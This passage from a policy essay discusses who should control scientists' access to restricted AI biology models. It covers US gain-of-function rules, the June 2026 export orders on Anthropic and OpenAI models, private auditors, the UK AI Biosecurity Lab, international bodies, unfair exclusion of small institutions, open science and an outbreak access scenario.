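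Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. If it might, an institutional committee of at least five members helps to assess the risks and write a plan for reducing them.
3. A named official at the institution certifies the application, under penalty of law.
4. An independent federal body reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
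5. The committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report this can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. The penalty may encourage people to report early, but it also punishes those who honestly failed to foresee the danger.

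The new approach can cover an organism that nobody thought to list, but it leaves more to judgement. A project with a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome gets no money, while one that "could potentially" produce it may go to review. Two committees could easily classify the same experiment differently. Agencies had 180 days to issue their own guidance, which may reduce such disagreements.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the policy. A scientist may use AI to design a new form of a virus unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The policy applies once a proposal includes making the virus. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) treats that monitoring as a main feature of the policy.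 For now, the AI company decides whether to help with the design and the government decides whether to pay for the experiment, but neither sees the whole project unless the scientist shows it to them.

### A project licence for AI, and nothing to seize

An AI company could adopt the form of these licences without waiting for a new law. A project licence would set out narrow permissions and an expiry date in one document. If a new person joined or the study moved to another virus, the scientist would apply to change the licence. The July policy already requires federally funded scientists to report changes in their aims or key staff, so a company could ask for a copy of that notice. This would add little paperwork and tie access to a project that someone outside the company had examined.

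AI companies could also easily copy the government's requirement for a named official, but their version would have less legal force. A university officer who lies in a federal application risks prosecution, while one who lies to an AI company mainly risks losing the university's account, unless the company can prove fraud.

Audits can be useful without covering everyone. The independent body under the July policy may check up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. If it checked 25% at random, a scientist who made one false statement would have a 75% chance of avoiding an audit, and one who made five would have about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of avoiding an audit on all of them. An AI company could audit approved projects in the same way, if the reviewers could recognise misuse.

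Withdrawing access is easier with AI than with exported goods. Egan and Heim point out that a government cannot take back an exported chip, whereas a provider can shut off a customer's remote access to one at any time. A developer that keeps a model's weights can likewise shut off a user's access to the model.

But licensing authorities can usually recover a physical object as well as withdraw permission. When the government withdraws a laboratory's registration for a select agent, the laboratory must destroy its stock or transfer it to someone who may hold it. Police can confiscate a radioactive source. Recovering biological material can still be difficult. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. An AI model's answer is not a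 physical object that authorities can seize, and the user can copy it without leaving a trace.

An attacker still needs materials, so a DNA supplier, a chemical manufacturer or the owner of a radioactive source may be able to stop someone whom an AI company wrongly approved. This works only if suppliers check all their buyers, including those who pay with private money.

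## Who should decide on access, and who may be left out

No law gives anyone the job of deciding which scientists may use a restricted AI model. AI companies mostly decide for themselves, though in June 2026 the US government took over part of the job at two of them. By contrast, a laboratory that wants to hold anthrax applies to an agency with a legal duty to decide.

A body that decides on access should meet four tests:

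- It has a legal mandate, meaning that a law or treaty both gives it the power to decide and limits that power.
- It has the expertise to tell a dangerous request from ordinary science.
- It is independent, so it gains nothing by approving or refusing a particular applicant.
- It has a duty to answer for refusals, by giving reasons and letting someone else review them.

The duty to answer matters because wrongful refusals are easy to overlook. If an approved user carries out an attack, people will ask who approved them, but they won't know about a treatment that a refused scientist would have found. Officials or staff who want to avoid blame will therefore refuse too often unless applicants can appeal to someone else. Somebody also has to audit the approvals, because a wrongly approved attacker has no reason to appeal.

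### AI companies

A developer can see how people use its model, often learns of new jailbreaks first, and can change a user's access within minutes. It can also start controlling access without waiting for a legislature. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favour identity-checked access, similar to banks' "know-your-customer" checks. They describe validating customers' information as one of the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

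The usual objection to letting companies decide on access is that they have too much at stake. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK AI Security Institute as prime minister, said in an interview carried by The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, accepts that developers understand the technology better than governments do. But developers answer to shareholders, define their own thresholds and can revoke their promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its restrictions if a competitor releases a model without equivalent protections.

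A developer whose model helped to start an epidemic would face ruin, as defenders of the companies can argue. That gives companies a strong reason to keep out dangerous customers but little reason to be fair to harmless ones. Checking a two-person laboratory may take as long as checking a drug company, and the laboratory may bring in far less money.

Developers may also compete with the applicants who seek access to their models. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has described early-stage research on a cancer therapy and on drugs for food allergies. A small biotechnology firm with a similar idea might have to explain its project to Anthropic to get access to Anthropic's best biology model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to find out, because the companies do not publish their refusals or offer an independent appeal.

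### The US government in June 2026

Supporters of government control argue that decisions about mass-casualty weapons belong with a government because courts can overrule it and voters can replace it. A government can also search criminal and intelligence records and bind every developer to the same rule.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within days the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) cited reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

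On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, after a review of its national security concerns, it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners, at the administration's request. There were roughly 20, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, while The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials approved the customers one at a time. Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

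The limit applied to the whole model, although officials were worried about cyberattacks, not biological weapons. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a test of long genomics analyses. Biologists who were not among the 20 or so customers had to wait for it because of a risk in another field.

The government did not do well on the four tests. The Commerce Department has legal power over exports, but OpenAI's customer list was based only on a request. The executive order signed that month provided only for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days, and officials had not finished designing them. Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, described the process as "No law. No process. No oversight."

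Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, questioned the technical case against Fable 5. He had reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. However, he may not have seen all the government's evidence.

The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and the company had sued. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but an order from an independent body would not have raised that suspicion.

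Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access as Commerce Department Lifts Export* that the government never explained the controls to Anthropic. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 26 June that its work on the government's concerns had produced "significant progress", so Anthropic must have known something about those concerns. Officials may have described a weakness without explaining why it justified barring every foreign national.

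Defenders of the government can point out that a dangerous model might do harm before any court could rule, and that the ban on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI accepted limits on its own models as the best path to a wider release, but objected to making them the long-term default because they kept the best tools from people who needed them. The need for speed is a fair defence of a short emergency order, but it does much less to justify choosing customers one by one without published criteria, which could become routine.

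### Licensed private auditors

The Belfer Center prefers to have private specialists do the technical work under public control. It adapts a proposal by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark:

1. The government decides what safety outcomes it wants.
2. It licenses private firms that have the expertise to test for them.
3. Developers have to pay for audits and red-teaming by the licensed firms.
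4. The firms can impose requirements and fines on developers.
5. Experts appointed by the government check how well the firms do their work.

This could solve a staffing problem. People who understand both AI and biological risk are scarce, and they can earn far more in industry than in government. A guaranteed market for audits would also attract investment in better tests.

But auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, giving high ratings to risky investments whose issuers paid them. To avoid this, the Belfer Center proposes that developers fund the system without choosing their auditors or paying them directly. It also proposes paying technical staff well and limiting their freedom to join a company they had audited.

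These rules address financial conflicts of interest better than the shortage of qualified auditors. If only a few dozen specialists can judge how much a model helps with virology, they will probably know one another, and some will later want jobs at the companies. Banning auditors from taking those jobs could discourage specialists from becoming auditors.

As proposed, the auditors would check a model's safeguards but would not decide whether a particular scientist may use it. They could easily help with those decisions by checking how companies make them. An auditor could send a company two applications for the same project, one from a famous university and one from a small college with equally good security, to see whether the company treated them alike. Auditors could also review a random sample of refusals.

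As an alternative, the Belfer Center considered requiring developers to insure against harm from their models, with lower premiums for safer models. An insurer would have to pay for harm caused by an attacker the developer had approved, but would lose nothing if the developer refused an honest scientist. Insurance would therefore probably make developers stricter about access without making them fairer.

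### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is setting up a different kind of independent body, a non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government announced it on 24 October in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The organisation will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies.

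| Company | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models |
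| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

The lab will receive access, but the announcement gives it no power to decide who else gets it. The government plans partnerships with universities and companies in Britain and abroad, but has not explained how outside researchers could join or whether they could use the restricted models.

The company commitments make up as much as two-thirds of the total. Unlike cash, model credits can't be spent on a rival's model or on hiring a critic. That arrangement is reasonable for a research laboratory that needs powerful models, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether OpenAI or Anthropic had treated an applicant fairly. The lab could still run analyses for people whom the companies won't approve and send them the results.

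### An international body

Outbreaks cross borders, but a virologist in Jakarta has no vote in American elections and no influence over an AI company in San Francisco. An international body could give such scientists a say in decisions about access. It could also offer states something in return for accepting limits, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival countries could agree on some limits. Out of self-preservation, the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The Belfer Center wants a treaty under which countries audit one another's AI safeguards, but only after the United States has adopted its own safeguards.

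The main objection to letting an international body decide on access is that it would take years to create and might then be unable to act. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to agree on inspections. Some member states might also want the dangerous knowledge for themselves, and a committee that included them could hardly be impartial about applications from their laboratories. Rival states can agree to deny terrorists access to a model and still disagree about whether a particular army institute should have it.

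Supporters can answer that the body could hear complaints from countries that developers refuse to serve, and publish its opinions, without having to decide every application. Even if it could not compel a company, it would create a public record of which countries lack access.

### Dividing the decision

No candidate meets all four tests, so the best arrangement probably divides the work. A legislature would define which capabilities need approval and list the permitted grounds for refusal. The company would check applicants and run the model, and the government would tell the company whether any applicant was legally barred. An independent reviewer would audit a sample of decisions and hear appeals within a set time limit.

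The appeals process is the hardest part to design. A company will not want the blame if a reviewer orders it to serve someone it distrusts and that person carries out an attack. The law would have to either protect the company from liability in such cases or limit the reviewer to criticising refusals. Criticism alone would be weaker, but it might be enough if the reviewer published how often each company ignored it.

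### Who is left out

Access rules tend to favour people whose institutions can produce the required paperwork. OpenAI's criteria for GPT-Rosalind included a named person responsible for safety and ways to prevent misuse by insiders. A large university has staff for this, but a public health laboratory in a poor country may have three scientists and no compliance office. OpenAI also limits its free academic seats to laboratories in the United States.

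An average error rate can hide this unfairness. In the earlier invented example, screening wrongly refused 5% of 10,000 applicants. The average would still be 5% if screening wrongly refused 2% of 8,000 applicants from well-known institutions and 17% of 2,000 applicants from small ones.

- Wrongly refused at well-known institutions: 8,000 × 0.02 = 160
- Wrongly refused at small institutions: 2,000 × 0.17 = 340

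The overall rate is still 5%, but small institutions now account for a fifth of the applicants and about two-thirds of the mistakes. A company that published only the overall rate would seem to treat all applicants reasonably well.

Independent scientists have no institution to vouch for them. The NTI framework also accepts a link to a relevant group, which may help some. Others would need a university or non-profit to sponsor their project and take responsibility for it.

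Rules based on nationality exclude people regardless of their record. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the mass removal of foreign researchers from American AI companies, even though they want tighter security. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies, that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance, and that expelling them would send their skills abroad. American biology also depends heavily on foreign scientists. A government may have good reason to distrust a particular foreign institute, but it can learn little about a person's intentions from their nationality.

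### Replication and open science

Many scientists object to restricted access even when it is fair. Science advances partly because independent researchers can repeat a result and find mistakes. If a paper depends on a model that only approved users can run, most readers cannot check the result. Even approved users may be unable to repeat it if the company has since changed or withdrawn the model.

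AlphaFold 3 is the best-known example. In May 2024 Nature published Google DeepMind's paper on the model without its code. Researchers could use a web server, but it limited the number of predictions a day and did not let them test potential drug molecules of their choice. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November the company released the code and let academics request the weights. By the end of the year other teams had published models that worked in much the same way.

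Advocates of openness also argue that a laboratory with its own copy of a model can use it during a network failure, adapt it to a local disease and keep patients' data in the building. They add that outsiders can look for flaws the developer missed, and that because defenders usually far outnumber attackers, a tool everyone can use may help people develop vaccines more than it helps them develop weapons.

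Supporters of restricted access reply that one attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Defenders need time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, and a pathogen can spread in the meantime. Developers also cannot take back published weights, but they can release a restricted model later. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a model could help make such weapons, releasing it publicly could be far worse than having a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are more likely than states to use it.

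The fact that a model's release cannot be undone does not settle whether to restrict access, because deaths for lack of a treatment are also irreversible. The disagreement is largely about how much a particular model adds to what anyone can already download. The case for openness is strong for most biological tools, and most proposals for restriction do not cover them. The case is weakest for a model that can design more dangerous versions of a human virus and has no open equivalent.

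Journals could limit the harm to replication when access is restricted. They could require authors to deposit their prompts and outputs, and ask the developer to keep the model version used in the study running for a few years. An approved laboratory with no connection to the authors could then repeat the work and publish whether it got the same result. This is slower than letting anyone try, and it will miss errors that only an unexpected reader would have noticed.

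### Power in a few hands

Whoever controls access to the best scientific models can influence which research gets done. A company could favour research on profitable diseases by processing those applications faster, without refusing anyone. A government could offer access to its allies and withhold it from countries that vote against it. The June order shows how quickly one department can cut off users around the world when the leading companies are all in its jurisdiction.

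Publishing the weights would prevent this, but it would give attackers the same freedom. It would be safer to have several suppliers in different countries, so that a scientist unfairly refused by one could go to another. However, an attacker rightly refused by one company could also try another. Sharing refusals, as the Australia Group's members do, would limit this problem if companies also gave their reasons, since a refusal for suspected misuse should worry a second company much more than a refusal because the first company doesn't serve the applicant's country.

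### A laboratory refused during an outbreak

Suppose a new virus is spreading in a country whose only high-containment laboratory belongs to the army. The laboratory's scientists want to use a restricted model to predict which mutations would make their diagnostic test miss the virus. The American company that owns the model denies them access because of the laboratory's military ties.

The refusal is understandable, because someone who wanted to evade diagnosis would find the same predictions useful, and Anthropic has banned users whose virus research was due to take place at a military institute. But the scientists cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government could intervene, though its decision might depend on its relations with the scientists' country. Auditors like those the Belfer Center proposes would not consider individual applications. The World Health Organization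 (WHO) may know the laboratory well, but it has no authority over the company.

One option is to give the laboratory the model's results but not access to the model. The laboratory could send its virus sequences to an approved institution, such as the AI Biosecurity Lab, which would run the model and return advice on the diagnostic test. The laboratory would then get the help it needs without the company having to trust the army.

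The country might not agree to this. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies abroad were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members reached a settlement in 2011, which covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that benefit from the sharing system now help pay for it, and those that make vaccines promise WHO some of their output in a pandemic. A country that feels cheated over an AI tool could likewise withhold data on a new virus, and scientists elsewhere would then know less about the threat.

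If the country refuses to send its data abroad, the company could offer temporary access. Named scientists could ask about this one virus for 30 days, with every request logged, and the model would still refuse to design more dangerous variants. Some risk would remain, because the army would keep whatever its scientists learned. That risk seems worth taking if the virus is already killing people and the questions concern diagnosis, but not if the scientists want the full model. The company and an outside reviewer would have to agree on these terms before an outbreak, because working them out during one could take weeks.
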